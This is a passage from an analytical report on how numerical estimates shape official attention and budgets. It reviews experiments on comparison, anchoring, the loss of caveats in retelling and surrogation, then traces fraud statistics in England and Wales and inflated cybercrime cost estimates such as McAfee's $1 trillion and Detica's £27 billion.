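The researchers tested several other explanations for the effect. People might read a number as a hint that the quality matters, but participants ranked a restaurant's cost above its distance about equally often whichever of the two was going to appear as a number. People might misjudge the gap between two bar graphs, but 77.6 per cent of those asked correctly said it was the same size as the gap between the numbers, and asking them did not reduce the effect. People might also think of numbers as more precise than words, but the effect was just as large when the researchers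 showed some participants a range, such as $25 to $45 for a meal, instead of a single price of $35. A statistical agency that publishes a wide range instead of a single figure is being more honest, but it should not expect people to give the figure less weight.

The evidence partly supports comparison fluency as an explanation. In two experiments, participants were asked how easy and comfortable each kind of information was to use. Controlling for their answers reduced the effect only from 29.5 to 25.6 points in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, leaving most of it unexplained. Another clue comes from a representative sample of 602 American adults, who chose which of two charities would receive a real dollar. The effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual numerical skill made no significant difference, which suggests that finance departments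 are not especially protected from it.

The effect also persisted when participants had money at stake. In one experiment, 1,000 participants "hired" another person for a quiz and earned money for each question that person got right. They leaned towards the candidate who was better on the numbered test, and those who saw the less useful test's results as numbers earned 6 per cent less. The weakest result came from outside the laboratory, where an advertisement on Facebook and Instagram invited people to vote for a charity. Only 236 of the planned 1,000 people took part. The shift was in the expected direction, from 35.6 to 48.3 per cent, but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065).

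### From hotels to risks

These results apply to AI risks only with some care, because in the experiments the words and pictures conveyed the same facts as the numbers. An official who compares a fraud total with a description of children becoming dependent on chatbots knows more about the size of the fraud problem, so giving it more weight may be reasonable.

None of the 21 experiments offered a choice between one option with a number and another without. If participants saw one hotel's price in dollars, they saw the other's in dollars too. The proposed mechanism relies on comparing two numbers, and an official who has only a fraud total has no second number to compare it with. A single number can still sway people, though not always. The closest test showed people one hotel and asked whether they would book it. For an expensive, highly rated hotel, 72.4 per cent said yes when the rating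 was given as a number, compared with 40.2 per cent when the price was. For a cheap hotel with a lower rating, the format made no significant difference.

The alternatives to numbers were also bland: bar graphs, rows of stars and phrases like "very good chance". Officials often hear about uncounted harms through the story of one victim, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which such stories drew more empathy than statistics. They also suggest that people may avoid numbers in moral choices, where using them can feel distasteful. Their experiments do not show that a fraud total would sway officials more than a bereaved parent's testimony.

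*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that people's valuations move towards the middle when options are hard to compare, so they overvalue lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large one. If officials do the same with risks that lack numbers, the largest of those risks would lose the most attention, and some small ones might get more than they deserve.

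### Estimates that stay close to a doubtful figure

The experiments so far used accurate numbers, but official counts of AI harm are often too low, as their publishers admit. People still rely on these counts partly because of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a figure already seen. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* describes the classic demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Participants then gave their best estimate. Those who had seen 65 guessed 45 per cent on average, and those who had seen 10 guessed 25 per cent.

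Anchoring can occur even when people know that the figure is wrong. *What have I just done?* describes the usual procedure, in which people recognise the number in the first question as incorrect but their estimates still move towards it. Its review of earlier work includes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, a risk for which no count exists. Anchoring can also persist after a warning. The encyclopaedia article *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which people guessed how many physicians a phone book listed. The researchers told them that the number they had just seen would "contaminate" their answers and that they should correct for it, but they still guessed higher than people who had seen no number.

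*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combined 2,601 results from earlier studies and found a large average anchoring effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people had an incentive to be accurate, or when the researchers tried to correct the bias. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such conditions in a new experiment with 1,968 people. Again, less informative numbers and attempts at correction reduced the effect, but incentives made little or no difference.

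An admitted undercount comes from a credible body and contains information. By the logic of both studies, it should influence estimates more than a random number from a wheel of fortune would, and some of that influence is sensible. Its publisher also tells readers that the true figure is higher. The meta-analysis links this kind of directional information to weaker anchoring, but the new experiment found that it had little or no effect. It therefore remains unclear whether telling readers this reduces the published figure's influence on their estimates.

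Other questions about anchoring remain open. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* cites replications in which forewarning did not change the size of the effect. This fits the phone-book experiment better than it fits the success of attempts at correction, though those attempts may involve more than a warning. Judging by the paper's title, an organisation could not easily test its staff for susceptibility and put the resistant ones in charge of estimates. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people, and anchoring disappeared in two of them.

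### How caveats disappear

Ministers and board members mostly hear about statistical reports from someone who has read the report or its summary, so a warning in the report can only work if someone passes it on to them. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) tested what happens to information when people pass it on. Participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message retelling it, with a bonus for doing so faithfully. Some forecasts came from a confident speaker with good evidence and others from a hesitant one. A second group then listened to either the originals or the retold versions.

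Retelling lost about a third of the information about the forecast itself and about 90 per cent of the information about its reliability. People who heard the originals changed their minds roughly twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one. For people who heard the retold versions, the forecast's reliability made almost no difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with numbers, which makes this version closer to the case of official statistics. One forecast predicted that a company's revenue would fall by "about 8%" and added that the speaker was only 10 per cent confident. About 45 per cent of participants passed on the revenue figure, and 25 per cent passed on the confidence level. Roughly half mentioned reliability, more than in the original experiment, but listeners still lost 89 per cent of the information about reliability, compared with 13 per cent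 of the information about the forecast.

Participants could recall a forecast's reliability when the researchers asked, and they rated it about as important to pass on as the forecast itself, but it did not come to mind while they were speaking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to mention both, the gap disappeared. This is encouraging because a reminder takes almost no effort to add. The equivalent in a ministry would be a briefing template with a compulsory line for "what this figure leaves out", although none of the participants worked in a ministry.

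Retelling made weak forecasts seem more reliable than they were and strong ones less reliable, so that both ended up looking average. A chain of briefings would therefore make a rough count of complaints seem more reliable than it is, and a careful survey estimate less reliable. In a later version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) report that retelling also made decisions based on the forecasts substantially less efficient.

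Graeber and colleagues give an example from government, the US intelligence agencies' 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A later review by RAND, a research organisation, found that the executive summary had dropped several of the report's qualifiers, and that people treated the conclusions as more definite the further the draft went up the chain of command.

### When the measure becomes the goal

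Anchoring concerns a single estimate, but organisations that use a measure for months or years face a different problem, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Managers lose sight of the goal the measure stands for and treat the measure itself as the goal. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track survey scores, and its managers might end up caring about the scores instead of loyalty.

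Choi, Hecht and Tayler's *Lost in translation* (2012) found in two experiments that managers use measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them, and that they do so less when their pay depends on several measures of the same goal. Their *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that managers who had helped to choose the strategy were less prone to this substitution. In the experiment reported in *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even without a link to pay. The results supported the idea that treating a measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. Consistent with this, the brain-imaging study *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded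 more to the names of measures than to the names of objectives.

Surrogation would lead organisations to neglect the uncounted part of a risk as well as the risks that aren't counted. Suppose a police force measures AI fraud by the number of AI-related fraud complaints. It would then overlook fraud in which the victim never suspected AI, and it would appear to fail whenever it got better at recognising deepfakes, because the count would rise. The experiments suggest that judging the force on several measures, such as complaints, bank records and a victim survey, would partly solve the problem.

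### Do officials behave this way?

Almost all the people in these experiments were members of the public or took the role of managers. Fewer studies have tested working officials, and the results are less straightforward. In 2021 the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government team, surveyed 192 federal employees from 22 agencies about the value of hypothetical programmes. About 13 per cent of those invited took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in evidence. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, what they achieved and how long the effects lasted.

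In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell report that officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so they valued a programme with 10 per cent more impact only about 3.3 per cent more. Members of the public were less sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.21. Two aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20. One showed the programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of impact into a single number. Both make comparison easier, so this result is the best sign that what Chang and colleagues found in the public also holds for officials.

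If officials react only weakly to the size of a programme's impact, they may also react weakly to the size of a harm. Correcting a fraud total from $1 billion to $6 billion might then change their decisions less than having a total in the first place. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials who knew the programme area were considerably more sensitive to the size of its impact, but those who reported experience with evaluation were not.

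Other studies show officials responding sensibly to the quality of evidence when they see it first-hand. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) gave American state and local education officials a choice of research studies, and they preferred larger ones and those from places similar to their own. In *How Research Affects Policy*, leaders of Brazilian municipalities wanted to see research findings and changed their beliefs in response. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme adjusted their views after seeing the evidence. The officials in these studies saw the details of the evidence, whereas Graeber and colleagues' listeners had only what somebody remembered to tell them.

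A cabinet or company board differs from the people in these studies in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect of numbers. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants decided alone, once, in a survey lasting two or three minutes. A cabinet has staff who can check a figure, rival departments that want to discredit it, and another budget next year. It also relies on briefings and repeated summaries, where people are most likely to leave out the caveats. A finance ministry may refuse to consider a request without a number, and that rule would make the number matter even if anchoring affected none of the officials.

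## Fraud enters the crime survey of England and Wales

The people in those experiments saw a number once and decided within minutes, whereas police chiefs and ministers in England and Wales have had ten years to respond to a new figure on fraud. The figure is better than most and comes from a large survey of victims. Its release dates are known, so we can check what the authorities did before and after it appeared.

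### The dark figure

Police records contain only the crimes that someone reports or an officer discovers. Criminologists call the rest the dark figure of crime, and they usually estimate it with a victim survey, which asks members of the public about their experiences of crime. Nelson (2026) recalls in *Lawless Britain* that Margaret Thatcher's government set up what is now the Crime Survey for England and Wales because most crimes go unreported. The survey's interviewers speak to about 30,000 people a year.

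A survey also avoids the jumps that follow a change in police procedure. Nelson notes that recorded robberies of business property rose by 67 per cent in the latest police figures, mostly because a rule change in April 2025 made forces record violent shop theft as robbery.

Much fraud goes unrecorded. Victims may not know they were deceived, may think the loss too small to mention, may feel embarrassed, or may not know where to report it. Yet for more than 30 years the survey did not ask about fraud. In the BBC's *Cybercrime and fraud scale revealed in annual figures*, John Flatley of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the government's statistical agency, said that when the survey began, nobody considered fraud a significant threat and the internet did not yet exist.

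### From 6.2 million crimes to 11.8 million

The ONS tried out questions on fraud and computer misuse between May and August 2015. In October it used the results to estimate that there were more than five million frauds a year, and it added the questions to the main survey. The BBC's *Nearly six million fraud and cyber crimes last year, ONS says* reported the first official estimate in July 2016, which was 3.8 million frauds and two million computer misuse offences, such as hacking and virus infections. Interviewers had asked the questions for only half the survey year, so the ONS scaled up the answers to cover the full year.

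Figures from a full year of interviews followed in January 2017. The crimes the survey had always covered came to 6.2 million, unchanged from the year before. Adding 3.6 million frauds and two million computer misuse offences brought the total to 11.8 million. Some press reports had already predicted that the crime rate would double. Full Fact's *Did crime rates just double overnight?* (2016) quotes the ONS's answer that "it would be wrong to conclude that actual crime levels have doubled", because the survey had not previously covered these offences.

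The new estimate was far better than the police count. In the same year the police recorded about 623,000 frauds, some 17 per cent of the number in the survey. By 2024 the police figure had more than doubled to 1.3 million, while the survey estimate had risen by only about 14 per cent, to 4.1 million. Most of the rise in the police figure came from a larger share of frauds being recorded, so a minister who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the growth in fraud. *Fraud falls 13% but remains most dominant crime*, from the consumer group Which?, puts the share of frauds reported to the police or the national reporting centre at less than one in seven. The 2024 police figure is almost a third of the survey estimate, probably because some recorded cases come from banks and other companies.

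The survey had weaknesses too. It covers households, so it missed frauds against businesses, and it counted a card payment that the bank refunded the next day in the same way as the loss of someone's savings. The National Audit Office's *Online fraud* (2017) reports that 2.4 million of the 3.6 million frauds involved an initial loss of money or goods, and that the victim got everything back in 1.7 million of those. That left about 700,000 incidents, a fifth of the total, in which the victim lost money or goods permanently. A police chief could accept the headline number and still argue that burglary did more harm per case.

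### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported on online fraud in June 2017, five months after the full-year figures came out. It concluded that government, law enforcement and industry had overlooked the problem for too long. One police officer in six worked mainly in neighbourhood policing, while fewer than one in 150 worked mainly on economic crime, which includes fraud and money laundering. Only 27 of the 41 police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who set priorities for local forces, mentioned online fraud in their annual plans.

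The staffing figures are from March 2016, before the first official estimate, so they show only where the police started. The commissioners' plans are better evidence of a response to the estimate. When the auditors checked the plans in April 2017, nine months after the survey first showed that fraud was the most common crime, 14 commissioners had still left out online fraud.

Central government had been working on fraud for a decade when the first official estimate came out in July 2016. It commissioned a review in the mid-2000s, set up a national fraud authority in 2008, and closed it in 2014, when the City of London Police, the force that now counts AI-linked reports, took over the national reporting centre. The Home Office, the interior ministry, launched the Joint Fraud Taskforce with the police and the banks in February 2016, so the taskforce cannot have been a reaction to the official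 series. The trial estimate of five million frauds, published in October 2015, may have encouraged ministers.

In July 2016 the policing minister, Brandon Lewis, responded to the new figures by saying that the government had "always known" these offences were happening, and pointed to £1.9 billion it had already committed to cybersecurity and cybercrime over five years. He cited the same sum when the full-year figures came out in January 2017. That day the chief inspector of constabulary, Tom Winsor, told the BBC that police forces' capability on fraud was "quite skeletal".

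### Staff

The fraud figure came out at a bad time for new spending. The police workforce had shrunk every year since 2010 and reached its lowest point in 2017. When the workforce grew again, the money went elsewhere. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, Boris Johnson's government announced the largest programme in 2019, to recruit 20,000 additional officers by March 2023. This target was not tied to any particular crime.

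Nobody publishes a consistent series for the share of police who work on fraud, but the available figures are all low.

| Date | Who is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Officers working mainly on economic crime | under 0.7% of officers |
| Year to March 2020 | Police personnel conducting fraud investigations | under 1% |
| March 2021 | 866 economic crime officers, including regional asset recovery teams | 0.64% of officers |
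| 2025 | 1,970 economic crime staff | about 0.8% of the whole workforce |

The 2020 figure comes from the National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud* (2022). The 2021 figure comes from Skidmore's *A ‘victimless crime’?* (2025), a Police Foundation report that the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 commissioned. Skidmore calls the 2021 figure a share of the total workforce, but 866 is 0.64 per cent of about 135,000 people, which fits the number of officers alone. If the figure does cover only officers, the share of officers had not changed five years after the survey began counting fraud.

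The 2025 figure comes from a law firm's analysis reported in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026). Economic crime staff rose 22 per cent, from 1,618 in 2020 to 1,970 in 2025. Police-recorded fraud and computer misuse rose 88 per cent over the same period, although the survey shows that such a rise is weak evidence of the true amount of crime. The 0.8 per cent share is the 1,970 divided by the 235,773 people listed for March 2025 in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026).

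The government does not seem to track this share closely. In March 2025 a member of Parliament asked what proportion of police staff had investigated fraud in the previous two years. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Economic Crime* (2025), gave no proportion but said that the National Fraud Squad, a network of specialist investigators in national and regional bodies, had grown from about 300 people in May 2023 to about 500.

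### Two strategies

The squad came out of the fraud strategy of May 2023, more than six years after the first full-year survey figures on fraud. Experts at the security think tank RUSI welcomed the strategy but called it long delayed. They noted that its 400 new officers would still leave fraud with about 1 per cent of police resources, although it made up 41 per cent of crime. One of them, Helena Wood, also complained that the government repeatedly left fraud out when it talked about crime levels, and said that crime was rising when fraud was included.

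In its current strategy, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029*, published in March 2026, the government promises to invest more than £250 million over three years. This includes £31 million for an Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies, banks, and telecoms and technology companies will pool data on fraudsters' phone numbers, websites and accounts. Spread evenly, the £250 million comes to about £83 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the £19.9 billion in total police funding that the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025) reports for 2025-26. Some of the money will go to advertising and victim support instead of policing. The Home Office had allocated over £160 million to public agencies for economic crime in 2025-26, but that covers more than fraud, so the two sums do not show whether spending on fraud is rising.

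The strategy uses the survey for its claim that fraud accounts for 45 per cent of crime, up from 31 per cent in 2016, and for the first measure by which the Home Office will judge its own progress. The department says it chose this measure because changes in reporting or public awareness do not affect the survey's estimates, which is a good reason.

Fraud's share of crime in the survey rose to 45 per cent mainly because theft, computer misuse and other offences declined. Between the years to September 2016 and September 2025, frauds rose from 3.6 million to 4.15 million, while all other crimes in the survey fell from 8.2 million to about 5.1 million. If those other crimes had stayed at their 2016 level, fraud's share would have risen only to 34 per cent. But the latest edition of the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales*, from October 2026, shows fraud itself growing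 by 11 per cent in a year, to 4.5 million incidents.

Officials sometimes misquote the figure. The College of Policing's *Fraud, cyber and economic crime training available* (2026) describes fraud as 45 per cent of "all reported crime", although the survey also counts unreported crime. In his speech *Fraud Strategy launch*, David Hanson, the minister responsible, applied the 45 per cent to the whole UK, although the share was 38 per cent in the Scottish survey. He also described the £14 billion economic and social cost of fraud as money that fraudsters take, though that cost includes more than stolen money.

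### Prosecutions

The strategy also says that fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56 per cent since 2015, based on Ministry of Justice data. Other figures make this credible. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, and about 82 per cent of prosecutions end in conviction, which implies some 4,400 prosecutions. A 56 per cent fall to that level implies about 10,000 prosecutions in 2015. A Thomson Reuters study reported by the Law Gazette found a similar number, almost 9,500 prosecutions for white-collar crime that year, although that category is presumably wider than fraud.

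The same study counted 6,669 prosecutions for white-collar crime in 2018-19, a fall of about 30 per cent over the years when the survey first showed fraud to be the most common crime. The Law Gazette also reports that the police inspectorate found many forces had cut their fraud teams.

Fraud prosecutions began to decline well before the survey changed. *Scammers face 'no risk of conviction'* (Austin, 2023) cites evidence to Parliament that there were close to 16,000 in 2010 and about 4,000 in 2022. Prosecutions seem to have levelled off at a low level since then. *Making the most of police reform* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026) puts them 42 per cent below their long-term median in 2024/25.

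Prosecutions are an incomplete measure of effort against fraud. About 70 per cent of fraud has an international element, and British police can rarely arrest a suspect in a foreign call centre. Blocking calls and freezing accounts may do more good, and the Home Office reports that law enforcement "disruptions" of fraud rose by 54 per cent in the year to March 2024. Fraud cases take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case, and extra detectives would only partly fix that delay. But fraud committed within the country is still common, and prosecutions would probably not have halved if the justice system had reorganised around its most frequent crime.

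### How much did the survey change?

The survey clearly changed what people in government said. Auditors used it to criticise the Home Office, and ministers cited it at the start of both strategies. Its influence on spending is harder to find, because other causes fit the timing of the spending better.

The government classified fraud as a threat to national security in February 2023. RUSI presents this as a response to fraud's 41 per cent share of crime and to a National Crime Agency estimate that losses could be as high as £190 billion a year. If so, the survey had some influence on the fraud strategy that followed in May, but so did the agency's much rougher estimate. The strategy was already overdue by February, so the classification cannot have started the work on it, though it may have helped to secure its funding.

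Politics explains the timing of the second strategy. Labour promised a new fraud strategy in its manifesto, won the election in July 2024, and assigned Hanson to write it. By then, the survey's fraud results had been much the same for eight years.

Perhaps the most important change came from pressure on behalf of victims, and it cost the police nothing. In September 2016 Which? complained to the Payment Systems Regulator that banks were failing customers whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. The regulator found that data on these scams were poor and that it had too little evidence to intervene. The new survey could not settle the matter, because it measured fraud in general. The regulator made reimbursement compulsory in October 2024, under a law passed the year before. Banks now have a financial reason to stop such payments, whatever share of officers the police assign to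 fraud.

The cost of fraud does not seem to have driven budgets either. In September 2025 a member of Parliament asked what fraud cost the economy each year and how that cost affected the Home Office's funding decisions. The minister replied that the department held no specific figure for the annual cost (Parallel Parliament, *Fraud*, 2025). He gave an estimate of £6.8 billion for 2019-20 and did not describe any effect on funding.

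A good count of fraud therefore had a strong effect on attention but a weak one on how resources were allocated, partly because knowing the number of frauds did not settle how to respond. Elected commissioners answer to local voters, but in 78 per cent of the frauds that Skidmore's colleagues examined from 2016-17, the victim and the offender lived in different force areas. Forces also have no agreed way to rank fraud cases by harm, and they select cases by how likely an investigation is to succeed. Only about 3.5 per cent of reported frauds pass that test. Spotlight on Corruption repeats a common explanation in policing, that crimes which do not "bang, bleed or shout" get lower priority.

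The survey may have contributed to the 22 per cent growth in economic crime staff since 2020 by prompting years of embarrassing comparisons between fraud's share of crime and its share of officers. Nobody knows how small the fraud teams would be without it. But forces can move staff quickly when ministers want them to, as they did in neighbourhood policing. The government promised 13,000 more neighbourhood personnel by 2029, and in the year to March 2026 forces added 3,814, even though the total workforce shrank. That is almost eleven times as many as they had added to economic crime in five years.

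## Cybercrime cost estimates and security budgets

England and Wales counted fraud carefully, but few detectives were moved to work on it as a result. Cybersecurity received large sums of public money while estimates of the cost of cybercrime were very weak. The two most famous estimates are $1 trillion, from the American antivirus company McAfee, which President Obama quoted in 2009, and £27 billion, which the UK Cabinet Office published in 2011 with Detica, a security consultancy. Only the second is an official statistic, but Obama's use of the first gave it much the same standing.

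### A trillion dollars in a press release

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a study of how the economic downturn was affecting the theft of company data. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), who investigated the study for the news organisation ProPublica, found that a marketing company had surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped to write the report. The companies surveyed had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property each in a year, or $4.6 billion in total.

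The $1 trillion figure appeared only in the news release that McAfee issued when it launched the report in Davos on 29 January 2009, not in the report itself. A McAfee public relations official later explained that people kept asking for a total, so technology, marketing and sales staff had worked one out. They multiplied the average loss per company, $4.6 million, by the number of similar companies in the countries studied. To reach $1 trillion, they must have assumed that roughly 217,000 companies lost as much as the ones that answered the survey.

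One of the Purdue researchers, Jackie Rees Ulmer, saw a draft of the release a few days before the launch and objected to the estimate. McAfee says nobody at Purdue told the company that the data could not support the estimate. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer listed as a contributor to the report, learned of the estimate only after McAfee announced it.

In February 2009 Obama ordered a 60-day review of cybersecurity. Its second page quoted McAfee's trillion-dollar figure and cited the company's news release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told ProPublica that she had trusted the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue, and that she became wary of it after making enquiries. By then Obama had used it in a speech (*Obama's Remarks on Cybersecurity*), putting the value of intellectual property stolen from businesses at "up to $1 trillion", where McAfee had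 written "more than". The U.S. Air Force's article on the speech, *President announces cyber security office*, changed this to $1 trillion in costs to consumers.

The figure probably did not prompt the review. Obama had been in office for nine days when McAfee published it, and the Bush administration, which Hathaway had also advised, had begun a national cybersecurity initiative a year earlier. General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, was still citing the figure in July 2012, when he urged Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation.

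Alexander also said that the security company Symantec put annual losses from intellectual property theft at $250 billion. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to find the figure's origin. Symantec had taken it from a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the FBI's director. The FBI denied developing the figure and pointed to a Justice Department document, which credited the Office of the US Trade Representative. That office referred the journalists to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, and the Chamber's source was the FBI.

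Two senators who sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 had cited both numbers. The bill failed in the Senate that August. A year later McAfee published a new study it had commissioned from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to HotHardware's *Intel's McAfee Division Alleged to Have Grossly Exaggerated 'Trillion-Dollar' Global Cost*, McAfee now accepted that its earlier figure might be three times the actual impact.

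### One false answer

McAfee's method would have been risky even if the company had shown its calculations. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley explain that most people lose nothing to cybercrime, most victims lose a little, and a few lose very large sums. An estimate that multiplies a survey's average loss by the whole population therefore depends on the answers of a handful of people.

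Suppose 1,000 people stand for a population of 200 million, so that each answer counts 200,000 times. Twenty of them have lost $200 each.

| What the survey hears | Losses in the sample | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty accurate answers of $200 | $4,000 | $0.8 billion |
| All twenty victims understate their loss by half | $2,000 | $0.4 billion |
| Twenty accurate answers and one false claim of $50,000 | $54,000 | $10.8 billion |

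The single false claim adds $10 billion, which is 93 per cent of the estimate. Under-reporting cannot cancel it, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If every real victim reported half their loss, the estimate would fall by only $0.4 billion.

One or two wrong answers can greatly distort a survey's estimate, even when a competent agency runs the survey. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total, tripling it. In 1983, one wrongly recorded answer raised the Federal Reserve's estimate of American household wealth by $1 trillion.

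"Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys" compares cybercrime surveys with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population the two averages have to be equal, so the answers must be wrong. Most of the gap disappears if researchers leave out the few people, mainly men, who claim very large numbers of partners. Cybercrime surveys have no similar cross-check to reveal such errors.

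Surveying more people does not always make an estimate more accurate. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a particular crime and two in 1,000 falsely claim to have, two thirds of the apparent victims will be false however many people are surveyed. Also, if half of all victims answer a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, victims will appear about five times as common as they are.

Uneven losses can also make an estimate too low, even when respondents report accurately, because a small sample will usually miss the people with the largest losses. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a survey of 1,000 American households has only a one in ten chance of including any of the few richest households that together hold 11 per cent of the wealth. Loss estimates from small samples will often be somewhat low and occasionally, when the sample includes someone with a very large loss, far too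 high.

False or exaggerated answers distort a survey's estimate most when it asks how much money people lost. The crime survey's estimate of 4.5 million frauds is much safer because it counts frauds, so a respondent who invents one adds about as much as any real victim. The FBI's totals are not extrapolated, so a false complaint of $50,000 adds $50,000. McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate was extrapolated from reported losses, so if one executive had overstated a loss by $100 million, the worldwide total would have risen by about $22 billion.

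### Twenty-seven billion pounds

The Cabinet Office's *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011) announced that cybercrime cost the UK economy £27 billion a year. The figure came from *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, which Detica produced with the Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance, a unit of the Cabinet Office. Detica calculated most of the total with a model rather than from surveys of losses.

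| Who bears the cost | Estimate | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | £21 billion | Theft of intellectual property, £9.2 billion; industrial espionage, £7.6 billion |
| Citizens | £3.1 billion | Identity theft, £1.7 billion; online scams, £1.4 billion |
| Government | £2.2 billion | Tax, benefit and other public-sector fraud |

Theft of intellectual property and espionage account for more than 60 per cent of the total, and Detica had no record of actual cases behind either. For intellectual property, it took the value that each industry adds to the economy, which is an official figure, and multiplied it by four estimates of its own:

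cost of theft = value added × share due to intellectual property × probability of theft × how far a thief could exploit it × effect on the owner's revenue

If each of the four factors multiplied together was 50% too high, the result would be about five times too high. Detica admitted that the proportion of intellectual property stolen "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence" and advised readers to treat the results as an illustrative guide. But that advice was in the introduction, while the executive summary gave the £27 billion estimate in large capitals and said the real impact was probably much greater.

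Some of the smaller items in Detica's estimate were no better supported. Detica assumed that every criminal attack on the tax and benefit systems was a cyber attack, and that people report one in 15 identity thefts.

Critics responded the same day. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011) pointed out that outsiders could not verify the calculations behind most of the total. According to Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*, Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics called the report "a grubby piece of puffery". Detica, owned by the arms manufacturer BAE, sold protection against cyber attacks. Straight Statistics' *More eye-watering figures for cybercrime* found that six newspapers, including the *Financial Times*, *The Times* and the *Guardian*, had nonetheless repeated the estimate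 largely uncritically.

The UK government promised more cybersecurity funding about four months before Detica's report came out in February 2011. Security Magazine's *UK Increases Its Security Budget* (2010) reported on 20 October 2010 that the prime minister, David Cameron, had promised more than £500 million of new money for a national cybersecurity programme. The National Audit Office's *The UK cyber security strategy* (2013) gives the full sum as £650 million over four years, with annual funding rising from £105 million in 2011-12 to £210 million in 2014-15. Detica's report mentions the £650 million as already announced.

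Ministers had been raising the priority of cyber attacks without a cost estimate. In 2009 the government ranked them below climate change, terrorism, failed states and the banking crisis. By October 2010 they were among the top four risks to national security. Cameron justified the spending by citing a rise in "unconventional threats". Detica's figure cannot explain the 2010 decision, though it may have helped to defend the programme or to win the larger sum of £1.9 billion later in the decade.

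In February 2013 the National Audit Office still cited Detica's estimate, along with a newer study from Cambridge, when it put the annual cost of cybercrime at between £18 billion and £27 billion. The auditors warned readers to treat a count of 44 million cyber attacks with caution, but gave no such warning about the cost. They also found that the government would struggle to show what the programme had achieved, partly because most of the spending was secret and partly because success would mean that nothing happened.

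### Attempts at a better measure

According to slides by Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge (2012), the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked Clayton's group to comment on Detica's £27 billion estimate and to update the group's own earlier work. The resulting paper, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated three kinds of cost that earlier estimates had mixed together: direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. It also separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that exist only because of computers.

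"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) found that traditional frauds such as tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year, while new computer crimes earned criminals only tens of pence per citizen. Defending against the new crimes cost far more than the criminals earned. For example, the owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam made about $2.7 million from it in 2010, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam.

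Anderson and colleagues gave no total, because they expected readers to quote it without the caveats. The £18 billion in the auditors' range presumably comes from someone adding up the figures in the Anderson paper's table.

The researchers based their advice on the breakdown of costs. The University of Cambridge summarised the advice as spending less on antivirus software and more on policing, since a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. A 2019 update reached broadly the same conclusions. In its abstract, reproduced in *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Schneier, 2019), the researchers also hoped that police would get more money now that policymakers had realised that crime was moving online and not falling. A single total, such as £27 billion, could not have supported this advice because it does not show whether money would be better spent on software or policing.

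Levi, a criminologist and co-author of the Cambridge study, thinks people have come to believe that only very high figures can win spending. The study was a small test of that belief, because it gave low figures for the newest crimes and the government's programme continued.

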